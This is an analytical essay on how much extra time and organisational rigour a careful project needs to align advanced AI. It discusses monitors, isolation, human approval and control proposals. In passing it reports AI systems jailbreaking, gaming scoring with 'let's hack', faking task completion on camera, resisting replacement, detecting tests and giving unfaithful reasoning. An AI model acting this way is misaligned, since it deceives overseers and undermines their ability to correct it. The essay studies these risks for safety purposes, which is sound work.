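Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and only 10% reliable, or completely unreliable, in cold rain. He calls a system reliable if it consistently does a specific thing in a specific situation, and robust if it keeps working when the conditions of use differ from those of testing (a distribution shift). He thinks language models are much more reliable than robust. As evidence, he points out that despite years of work, nobody has made one that users can't jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions). The reader thought both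 of them would still want plenty of testing on small systems but differed over how much it would help with alignment more broadly.

Challenger's boosters also went through distribution shifts. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol had fired its test motors horizontally, although the boosters flew upright, and that nobody had required qualification tests to use the flight configuration. The launch then took place in colder weather than any before it. A long record of passed tests is weak evidence of how a system will perform in conditions that none of the tests included.

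Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud systems, reported that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last. The system can do less, changes take longer, and staff have to watch it more closely. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yudkowsky's 2014 remark about getting from 90% to near-certainty with little extra effort. He seems to have had a project's whole approach in mind, whereas a cloud system has many small, separate faults to remove.

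### Learning from small failures

Most software companies release a product, see what breaks and repair it, rather than protecting everything in advance. AI developers could do the same if their systems became more capable in small steps. In the ten-part example, allowing for one survivable failure raised a half-protected project's chance of success from 22% to 78%, so repairing failures as they appear is a serious alternative to overengineering.

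Byrnes replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the distribution shift. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when AIs spread around the world on their own and could seize power irreversibly, and no safe test can reproduce that. He compares the step-by-step approach to checking whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere by testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful.

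The comparison fits dangers that give no warning until it is too late, but many dangers do give warning. The Shuttle's O-rings, for example, had been coming back scorched since its second flight in 1981. NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe return made the next launch look less risky than it was.

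Small failures therefore help only if builders are willing to stop when they see one, and only if the failures appear while the AI is still weak. An AI like Christiano's employee, who cares only about good reviews, would behave well as long as someone could catch it. Gradual deployment can reduce the precautions needed against ordinary faults, but it gives little protection against a fault that appears only when the AI could get away with it.

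### Adding safety later

A project might also hope to save time by building the AI first and making it safe once the design has settled. In MIRI's dialogue between Amber and the security expert Coral, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods. Its leaders intend to think about security after they have a prototype and a small pilot market. Amber asks how they could plan security earlier, when they don't yet know what they will be securing.

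Coral answers that every startup's business plan turns out to be wrong too, and startups still need one. A written plan shows whether the founders' assumptions fit together, which to test first and when one has failed. She is willing to leave some of the security work until later, provided the plan says what the work is and when it must start, but she objects to treating robustness as something a company can "bolt onto software as an afterthought". Amber imagines securing an operating system by spending a couple of days adding passwords. Coral points out that this leaves the rest of the system as fragile as before.

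The Shuttle's joint shows how delay can make a problem harder to correct. In September 1977, NASA's chief engineer for the motor reported that some colleagues wanted to correct the joint, perhaps by redesigning parts that hadn't yet had their final machining. By the end of August 1985, Thiokol had 43 possible designs for a better joint, but one of its engineers wrote that some of the long-term solutions would take several years to incorporate. Challenger flew with the old joint five months later.

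Current AI is a partial counterexample. OpenAI trained GPT-3 first and taught it to follow instructions afterwards. Developers can leave a property until later if further training can add it to a finished model. Requirements that determine the model's design are harder to postpone. If developers decide only at the end that people must be able to follow the AI's reasoning, they may have to start again with a different design.

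### Complexity and the minimality principle

Protecting every part can also make a system less safe, because each protection is one more thing that can go wrong. The joints in the Shuttle's booster rockets had a second O-ring to back up the first. According to the Presidential Commission, the joint had to be longer to fit the second ring, which made it bend more easily under pressure, and the bending could keep that ring from sealing.

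NASA also checked the seals before flight by forcing air into the joint. It eventually raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch because engineers believed that at lower pressures the putty shielding the rings from heat could hide a bad seal. This type of joint had one case of damage in nine flights under the old pressures, but more than half of the flights had damage under the new one. The likely reason is that the air blew holes in the putty, which then let jets of hot gas through.

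The ten-part example shows roughly when this risk outweighs the benefit. If each protection has a 5% chance of introducing a fatal new fault, protecting all ten parts succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 50% for protecting nine. Leaving a part exposed is better only when the chance of a new fault exceeds 20%, the share of parts that are weak. With a hundred parts and still only two weak ones, the limit falls to 2%, so the objection is strongest for large systems with few weak points.

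In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral accepts extra lines of defence if they don't make the whole system harder to understand. She makes fun of a programmer who encrypts a file of passwords and hides seven keys in seven places. An attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the attacker in. It's better to store each password in a scrambled form that the computer can check but can't turn back into the password, so that the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

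Extra copies of an AI raise the same problem, because copies of the same model are likely to go wrong in the same cases. One of Byrnes's commenters suggested that if 99.9% of the AIs in a datacentre were aligned, builders could use redundancy, as engineers do to make reliable systems from unreliable components. If three AIs voted and each went wrong independently in one case in a thousand, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. But if they always went wrong in the same cases, the majority would still be wrong one time in a thousand.

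The safest way to deal with a dangerous part is often to leave it out. Yudkowsky applies this idea to AI in *Minimality principle* (2017). He assumes that every bit of extra power makes the first sufficiently advanced AI a bit more dangerous. He therefore thinks this AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next such AIs from destroying the world six months later. By this he means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky in the ordinary sense.

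The same rule applies to the AI's own thinking. If some kind of thinking is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the AI should do as little of it as possible. Yudkowsky's example is searching every field at once for strategies to reach a goal. The AI would mostly search within a single field. It would need the operators' permission to search more widely, and they would check the results before it went on.

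The principle concerns how dangerous the AI is, and following it may require more precautions. The permissions and checks are extra work that a corner-cutting project would skip. In return, the builders have less to protect. If six parts could do the job instead of ten, six protections could cover the whole system.

To follow the principle, builders must know which kinds of thinking are dangerous, and Yudkowsky's first premise is that their understanding will be limited. But a rough idea may be enough. Even without knowing exactly how a wider search would go wrong, the operators of the enzyme-designing AI could let it search freely within chemistry and make it ask before using what it knows about people or computer networks. They would lose time whenever the AI had to wait for an answer.

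## Which technical precautions would a task-directed AI need?

A project can try to build an AI that does only what its operators ask, and it can put checks around the AI in case that attempt fails. Yudkowsky's 2017 list consists mostly of checks. This section starts with the AI's design because how much the checks have to catch depends on it.

### Painting all cars pink

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines telling an AI to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. An AI powerful enough to do this could go wrong in many ways. It might paint everything pink to be sure of getting every car. It might use white paint under a pink light because white paint is cheaper. It might build tiny self-copying machines that keep multiplying after they finish the last car.

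The operators first have to give the AI the right goal. If they hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and say "do this", the AI receives only pixels, and it might learn to put pink pixels in front of the camera. In a comment on the page, Christiano described a real case he had heard about from the researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot that was meant to put a block into a slot held the block where it only looked inserted on camera. Christiano thinks the researchers fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints.

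Training examples can also fit more than one goal. Suppose a system learns to spot camouflaged tanks from photographs, but all the tank pictures were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of empty forest on cloudy ones. The system may have learned to recognise sunshine. A careful project would want it to notice the ambiguity and ask which goal was intended. Developers still haven't solved the general problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes an AI that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems.

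An AI with the right goal can still do harm while pursuing it. A list of harms to avoid would be long, and one omission could be disastrous. A low-impact AI would instead avoid all large side effects. Its designers would be hoping that "large" is easier to define than "bad". For example, if asked to paint cars, the AI would use spray guns rather than self-copying machines.

Nobody has defined impact well enough for this. The reference article *low impact* works through several attempts. If impact means the number of things an action affects, every action has the maximum impact, because even a switching transistor moves electrons that very slightly influence everything around them. A penalty on impact would then be the same for every plan, so it wouldn't affect which plan the AI chose. An AI with a crude picture of the world might not realise this during training, so the measure could seem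 to work and then fail once the AI understood more physics.

Impact could instead mean the difference between the world with the plan and the world without it. But then the AI has a reason to cancel the results of its own work. After curing cancer, it might kill as many people as it had saved, to keep the death rate unchanged. Two AIs sharing a job might each calculate that it had no impact, since the other would have done the work anyway.

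A rough measure could still be useful. The operators could approve certain consequences in advance, such as owners noticing that their cars are pink, and tell the AI to keep all others small. Or the AI could sort a plan's side effects by size and show the operators the largest. The AI could do this without knowing which effects are bad, but a person would have to review the list.

Even a good impact measure could be dangerous if the AI pursued it too hard, for example by freezing everything within reach so that nothing could change. Mild optimisation means doing a job well enough and then stopping. As Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains, a modest target doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the AI gets the maximum score as soon as one car is pink. It can never be completely certain that the car is pink, so it can keep using energy to raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond. If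 its operators tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it may stop early, but it may also choose an extreme plan or build a second AI that has no such limit, since these meet the requirement too.

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" partly solves this by choosing at random among the best plans, say the top 1%. Suppose there are a million possible plans for painting a car, and the highest-scoring one would be a disaster. A quantilizer will choose that plan once in 10,000 times, while an AI that always takes the top plan will choose it every time. Once in 10,000 is still a hundred times more often than if the quantilizer picked at random from all million plans. A quantilizer may also be unable to achieve good results that would be very unlikely without its help.

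Conservatism means staying close to examples that people have already accepted. After seeing several safe burritos, a conservative AI would cook another one much like them, even if nobody had warned it about poison. It would paint cars with ordinary paint and tools. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* adds that the AI must compare the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, since a poisonous burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Christiano objected that a conservative AI would be at a significant disadvantage against one that could use any method.

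The builders can also limit what the AI is able to do. Yudkowsky sums this up in *Limited AGI* as "don't run the search". If the AI never looks for new kinds of nanotechnology, its builders don't have to make sure that it rejects the dangerous ones. However, a general AI doesn't have separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can simply weaken one of them.

Developers now have some crude ways to limit a model's knowledge. Casper and Mindermann cite research in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after training did. The best methods for making a finished model forget something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. These experiments show that removing knowledge is possible but difficult. They are weaker evidence about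 an AI that stays with its builders, because they studied outsiders retraining a model they had downloaded.

The AI must also accept correction. An abort button that only switches off the AI isn't enough if its machines keep painting. Each machine, and every copy it makes, needs its own off switch. The AI should also ask before it develops new technology or takes over more resources. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital* lists two likely problems with asking: the AI has to judge which questions are worth asking, and it must avoid manipulating the person who answers. In experiments, some current models have tried to avoid being replaced, according to Casper and Mindermann, so developers can't assume that an AI will accept correction just because it follows instructions well.

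### Is a limited task really easier?

Yudkowsky treats these goals as separate research problems. Christiano argued in his comments for handling nearly all of them through learning. An AI told to paint all cars pink would treat the instruction as evidence about which steps its operators would approve of. If they rejected plans with huge side effects, it would learn to avoid such effects without anyone having to define impact.

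If Christiano is right, a careful project can save a lot of work by training for several goals at once. But it must then judge plans accurately, including plans that people find hard to understand. Christiano accepted that even on his view, building a good enough judge meant solving several big research problems. His approach is closer to how developers train models today, so it takes less extra work at first. But people still can't reliably evaluate the work, which is the problem Leike expected to make current techniques fail.

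Some alignment researchers make a more basic objection to task-directed AI, which is that teaching an AI a limited task may be no easier than teaching it broad human values. The concept of what an agent wants is fairly natural, and mathematicians might be able to define it briefly. The word "undesirable" in "Paint the cars without undesirable side effects" covers most of what people care about, so the task is less simple than it looks. An AI would have to know, for example, that owners want to see their cars but don't want to breathe in the paint.

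Defenders of the limited task reply that it is more practical, even if it isn't simpler in theory. An AI meant to act on human values would have to learn them from data collected while it was still weak, then apply them to situations nobody had considered. The people rating its answers could be mistaken or deceived. The defenders also doubt that anyone could finish this work within the few months or years before a rival built a dangerous AI. Operators of a limited AI could restrict what it thinks about, for instance to the contents of a small sealed space.

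Critics point out that work inside a sealed space can still affect the outside, for example by producing a lot of waste heat. Defenders answer that ordinary monitoring should catch the heat, because it isn't being deliberately hidden.

This reply is convincing for a task like designing enzymes, where the AI can work in isolation and people can test the results. It is much weaker for painting every car on Earth, because the AI would have to act almost everywhere and would keep encountering things that people care about. An AI with a limited task is easier to align mainly when the task is limited in space and in the kinds of action it requires, and it doesn't help much if the task is merely easy to state.

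### Yudkowsky's checks

Most of the extra work in the 2017 list comes from checks the builders wouldn't need if they could be sure they had met all the design goals.

Restricted self-improvement guards against an AI rewriting itself into something that its builders don't understand or that no longer follows their limits. The AI is allowed to optimise only parts of itself that are small, fairly safe and not vital for people to understand. People have to do the rest of the programming, which is probably the largest source of extra work on the list if AI systems become much faster than people at AI research.

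Transparent parts make it harder for an AI to pursue a hidden aim. Where trustworthiness matters most, the builders would have to write something simpler than an enormous neural network, because nobody could follow what such a network was doing. The simpler part might take longer to write and perform worse. They would also build new components for monitoring the AI. They would have to rework any new optimisation method to fit the AI's task limits, and then everyone on the team would have to check it.

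Yudkowsky also suggests a partly separate AI that inspects the first one. The builders would train it on different data, with an emphasis on safety concepts, so it would be less likely to share the first AI's mistakes. The project pays for a second round of data and training, and for computing every time the inspector runs. The project also has to check the inspector. Casper and Mindermann call this a core gap in current research, because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI without verifying that the overseer is aligned. One proposal is an overseer with no goals or plans of its own. It would only estimate the chance that an action breaks a safety rule, and the action would not go ahead if that chance was too high.

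Isolation keeps the AI from copying itself elsewhere or influencing people outside the project. Yudkowsky would keep the AI off the internet, and he would not run it on Amazon's servers because he wouldn't trust Amazon with the code. The project would have to buy and maintain its own computers and work without many online tools. An isolated AI could still design enzymes, and people could carry the designs to a laboratory. But it couldn't paint cars, so a project with a task like that would have to give up some isolation.

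Before the AI acts, its operators would talk with it at length about what it expects to happen. They could then reject a plan with a consequence that nobody had thought to forbid, such as paint that keeps spreading. Meanwhile, other programmers would slow the AI down and examine its internal reasoning, in case its answers were incomplete or false. These checks would delay every important use, which would be workable for an AI that carries out a few large tasks but not for a commercial product that answers millions of requests a day.

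Yudkowsky's careful project would stop everything when something surprising happened. This guards against a team patching each fault until the system seems to run again, without finding out what went wrong. Nobody can accurately predict how much time the stops would take, because that depends on how often the AI surprises its builders. A project with many false alarms could lose months.

The last item is "a tad more testing", which now looks like an underestimate. Casper and Mindermann report that models can often tell when someone is testing them. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw one recent Claude model do this so often that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Developers therefore have to make tests that look like real use, which takes more work than running more tests of the old kind.

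### Human approval

Yudkowsky would also have people approve every major event. His design works only if the monitoring catches all such events. Waiting for approval limits how fast the AI can work.

Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them are major, and each major action takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing the 100 major actions takes 25 hours a day, which four people can do. If the AI takes a hundred times as many actions, the reviews take 2,500 hours a day, and the project needs over 300 full-time reviewers.

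| Actions a day | Share that are major | Actions to review | Hours of review | Reviewers working 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 313 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 25 | 4 |

To keep the same four reviewers, the project would have to treat only one action in 10,000 as major. If it kept the 1% rule without hiring anyone, each reviewer would have about 12 seconds per action.

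Hiring more reviewers also doesn't remove all of the delay. If a task has 40 major steps and each depends on the one before, the reviews take ten hours, however many reviewers are available. A corner-cutting project could avoid this delay by going straight from one step to the next, although the AI in the careful project can work on other tasks while it waits for approval.

The calculation assumes that every review is careful, but sending more actions for review can make the reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so a malicious action near the end of the queue may get through.

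Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. When several people labelled 125 actions for the same paper, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the project responded by having two people review each major action, the busier AI would need 625 reviewers, and this might not help much if both reviewers overlooked the same things. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who read a detailed display of an AI's steps missed small errors with important effects. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), these records are often long and dense, and the AI produces them quickly.

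The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity describe approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft wants people to review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Google DeepMind expects attackers to tire reviewers on purpose or show them summaries that make a harmful action look harmless.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue grows too long, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more reviewers. The project should also plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Planting one for every 50 real requests would add 50 hours of review a day for the busier AI. These measures make approval more reliable but cause delays that a corner-cutting project would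 avoid.

### Hand-built parts and trained networks

Several of Yudkowsky's checks depend on programmers being able to work on one part of the AI at a time, though his remark about cars and planes shows he knew a general AI might not divide into separate parts. Today's developers train large networks whose parts have no clearly separate functions. They can use substitutes for these checks, but most give less assurance.

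| Yudkowsky's measure | What it assumes | Nearest substitute for a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The AI improves only small, non-vital pieces of itself | It has pieces that it can rewrite separately | Limiting the AI's access to computing power and reviewing the code and training data it produces |
| Trusted points contain no enormous network | Programmers can write those parts another way | Reading the model's written reasoning, studying its internals and filtering its inputs and outputs |
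| Each optimising part meets the same task limits | Programmers add these parts one by one | Training on human feedback and restricting the tools the AI can use |
| Minor goals stay within one field | Programmers can see and separate the AI's goals | Sorting actions by risk before the AI carries them out |

The other checks are easier to apply to a trained network, because developers can isolate it, inspect it with another model, question it or switch it off without knowing how it works inside.

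Reading a model's written reasoning takes little work, but the reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Casper and Mindermann describe models whose written reasoning gave a logical argument when the answer had come from a hint, such as the correct answer always being "B". Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good may also teach it to hide what it is doing. Casper and Mindermann think it's still unclear how much practical value there is in studying a network's internals, compared with simpler methods.

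Yudkowsky's list therefore takes less time with trained networks, partly because developers can't carry out some of its precautions, such as building transparent components. Omitting any precaution would save time in the same way, and a project that insisted on his original standard might have to wait for new research.

### Later lists of precautions

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to agree on the least developers should do as AI takes over AI research. Their four recommendations, tied to two levels of capability, came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

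A developer reaches the first level when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how it trains its systems, tests them and establishes that they are safe. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Both measures must work even if the agents try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

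The second level is more speculative. AI agents reach it if they could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with relatively little computing power and only a handful of human helpers. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before agents reach this level, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks. They should also have enough security to prevent AI systems from copying themselves outside the developer's control and well-funded attackers from stealing them.

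Three of the four recommendations resemble items on Yudkowsky's list. Understanding the training process serves some of the same purposes as transparent parts, detecting misuse is a form of monitoring, and strong security serves some of the same purposes as isolation. The fourth, telling governments, isn't on his list. Clymer and colleagues also address a problem with AI inspectors by advising developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. They don't ask for low impact or mild optimisation. Their checks are meant to work on an AI whose goals may be wrong.

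This "bare minimum" would take a lot of work. Clymer and colleagues expect protection against the most capable attackers to require years of work and to go far beyond what leading companies do now. If they are right, the sufficient minimum is much larger than the customary one. Their list is based on agreement among the workshop's participants, and nobody has tested whether the four measures together would be enough.

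Clymer and colleagues also say that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. That is longer than the maximum delay of two years in Yudkowsky's proposition, but a developer can prepare while it continues to improve its models. Preparation slows the project only if the AI is ready before the precautions are. A developer that started when the paper came out in April 2025 would need until at least April 2027 to prepare most of these practices.

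The companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for AI agents. Several are close to Yudkowsky's ideas. An agent should have only the access it needs, people should be able to interrupt it and understand what it is doing, and they should oversee its important decisions. Low impact and mild optimisation are not among the ten. The report does include flagging irreversible actions, a rough, workable version of showing operators a plan's largest side effects.

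Other principles deal with problems that Yudkowsky's list leaves out. His careful project keeps its AI away from the internet, whereas companies now release many agents that work online and meet agents belonging to other people. The companion report therefore includes principles for tracing each agent's identity and keeping groups of agents stable. A project that sent thousands of agents out to paint the world's cars would need these measures in addition to nearly everything Yudkowsky listed in 2017, though one that kept a single enzyme-designing AI in a sealed building could probably skip most of them.

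## What would the organisation building it need?

Monitoring, isolation and human approval only help if the organisation keeps using them when they become inconvenient. Managers who fear a rival can switch them off, and a spy or a departing employee can take the AI's code to people who have no such safeguards.

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good project would look like. He replied with six requirements, which became public in 2022. He described several levels of performance for each, although he said he normally thinks only in terms of "adequate" and "not adequate".

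| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in charge don't oppose the whole idea of aligning AI | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that staff may erase the AI to stop its release |
| Closed research | Staff may keep some discoveries secret, at a moderate personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
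| Security against theft | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders explicitly aim for what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding disaster first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that an AI won't automatically obey them | A technical lead with deep security skills has almost unlimited authority |
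| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead that rivals couldn't obviously close |

A project is limited by its weakest part. If a company that screens all its staff merges with one that only has them sign secrecy agreements, the new company will have unscreened staff. The requirements are also hard to meet together. If a project had an 80% chance of meeting each of the six, independently of the others, and meeting all six guaranteed success, its chance of success would be 26%, barely above the 25% required by the 2017 proposition. Good leaders would probably improve several of the six at once, so the real figure could be higher, but even a project that meets all six could fail.

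### A dangerous year

Closed research, security and a lead matter so much to Yudkowsky because he assumes that, for at least a year, the project will have an AI it can't yet align well enough for the AI's most important task. That task is to stop anyone else from destroying the world soon afterwards. During that time, somebody with the code could remove the safeguards, trade transparency for capability, run the AI at full power and cause the catastrophe immediately.

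A thief would only need to be less careful with the AI, not improve it. If several governments stole the code, Yudkowsky thinks each would fear the others and at least one would get the safety question wrong. He also guesses that if the project's key ideas leaked, a rival could build sooner, and with 10% of the labour, an AI that nobody can align.

A rival that reached the same stage independently would be as dangerous as a thief, so the project's lead has to be longer than the dangerous period. A two-year lead would leave a year to spare after a one-year dangerous period, but it would be of very little use if someone stole the code in the first month. In his summary, Yudkowsky calls for a lead of at least one year, but his "adequate" level is two. Two years would also cover the smallest delay his 2017 proposition predicts, however long the corner-cutting project takes.

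The length of the dangerous period is a guess, and he doesn't show how he arrived at it. A few months' lead might be enough if the period lasted a month, but very few organisations could expect to keep the secret for five years. A thief would also need enough computing power to run the AI at full strength, which would stop most criminals but not a large government.

His requirements for leadership follow from what he expects after the first task-directed AI is built. He expects that AI to remain far weaker than a true superintelligence and to need constant supervision. It couldn't defend itself if someone else built a superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other project closely. In practice, they could veto anything anyone wanted to do with advanced AI. People with that much power would need to be unusually trustworthy, and a project can't easily test this in advance.

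One reader objected that this plan amounts to building an AI that can take over the world and deciding afterwards how to use it. He would rather have researchers work out how to give an AI good values before anyone builds one, then spread the knowledge widely so that whoever builds it first can use it. His approach needs far less trust in any one organisation, but defenders of task-directed AI doubt that anyone could finish the research in time.

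### Security mindset

Yudkowsky calls alignment mindset "the real killer" among the six, because nobody has written clear instructions for acquiring it. It combines an understanding of how AI systems think with security mindset, the habit of making a system's safety depend on only a few assumptions that have been checked. A MIRI dialogue contrasts security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one.

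The dialogue gives the example of companies that didn't want email replies from their customers, so they used return addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. An engineer with ordinary paranoia might have thought of this and decided it was unlikely, while one with security mindset would have noticed that the design relied on the messages going nowhere and changed it without estimating the risk.

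Yudkowsky describes applying the same habit to AI. He wanted a system to measure its own rate of improvement, in case it had a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress was unlikely, but Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on anyone's guess about speed. The system could suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check the result. If the suspension works, it doesn't matter whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. The drawback is that work stops each time the system reaches the limit.

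In MIRI's other dialogue, Coral says the drone company can't get this skill by hiring an adviser. Amber has suggested that its investors ask for a special adviser on robustness who would report to the chief technology officer, but Coral says the adviser would have to win an argument every time she wanted a risky service switched off by default. The company's head is worried about competitors and resists anything that slows him down, such as starting again in another programming language or having a board review every change to the code. Coral says a secure operating system would need three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

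Coral adds that people without the skill can't easily recognise it in others, so such a company may hire someone who only talks well about risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares of MIRI, with Christiano as a possible alternative, but an outsider who lacks the skill has no way to check this claim. Yudkowsky may be right that the skill is rare, but his evidence is mostly his own impression of the people he has met.

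### Who can stop the work?

Authority matters most when someone has to stop the project. In many alignment plans, developers use each model, while they can still control it, to help make the next one safe, and they decide before each step whether to continue. If a project makes ten such decisions and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

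Even a project whose technical methods work could fail for organisational reasons. The warning signs may be subtle, and people tend to miss things that would force them to abandon a plan. A pause also leaves much of the staff with nothing to do, so managers may put it off or let capability researchers carry on with work that makes the problem worse. Researchers who disagree with the pause can resign and take what they know to a less careful company.

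The organisation's leaders would have to decide early what would make them stop and what everyone would do during the pause. They would also need to keep safety among their top few priorities, because anything lower tends to give way to deadlines. A large company may need years to change its habits, so it can't wait until its AI is dangerous to start.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes rules for some of this. She considers what would happen if the US government took over AGI development and ran it as a single project, without arguing that the government should do so. Under her rules, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer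 pause would need approval from more senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision.

Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord to stop production when they suspect a fault. An AI project would have to worry more about sabotage, since an employee could interrupt an expensive training run on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour would reduce this risk.

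The project would also stop at planned checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing was safe enough. The board, made up of technical experts able to judge the argument, would have to agree by more than a simple majority, and Congress would give it the legal power to refuse.

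Her other proposals include a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe separately from the people managing the risks, limits on how far AI systems may speed up the research, and a group that plans for crises with other countries. Another group would develop ways to verify international agreements on AI. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it.

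She doubts that anyone can produce a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before it becomes possible to train such a model, and concludes that pauses are likely. This supports Yudkowsky's view that safety takes calendar time, but she doesn't estimate how long the pauses would last. Unlike a company, a government project could set a single standard without a domestic rival undercutting it, though it would still face foreign competitors.

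Yudkowsky opposed trying to create a project like this. He thought a giant government project could in principle spend ten extra years on alignment, but that nobody could give it trustworthy leaders, so it would only become a more dangerous competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is an attempt to solve this problem, though a board has power only while the government respects its votes.

### Budgets and computing power

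In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Spending a third on safety adds 50% to what a project would otherwise spend, because safety then costs half as much as everything else. Yudkowsky's 50% refers to time rather than money.

OpenAI made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, in May 2024.

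The promise was vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% at first with most of it in the final year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

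Kahn's account partly supports Coral's point about authority. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, was an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist. He voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power, but one of them said the shortage had begun before that. A cofounder's support may be necessary, but it wasn't enough to get the team what OpenAI had promised.

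The team's share also doesn't include all of OpenAI's safety work. After Leike resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they wanted a greater emphasis on rigorous testing of models under development. Such testing is also safety work, and other teams' budgets would cover it. But the shortage hurt research on systems that nobody had built yet, which is the work most relevant to Yudkowsky's proposition. One source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

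### How independent assessors grade the companies

Outsiders can't easily audit a company's safety spending, but they can grade its safety practices. The best-known grades for 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of independent experts assessed nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, 3 a B and 2 a C. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

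The leaders' scores had improved slightly since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. The 2026 edition uses more indicators, so changes this small may be due more to the test than to the companies.

A company can also earn a C overall while doing badly in the area that matters most here, because the grade includes things that have little to do with controlling a superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that in the index's previous edition, every company got a D or an F for "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival.

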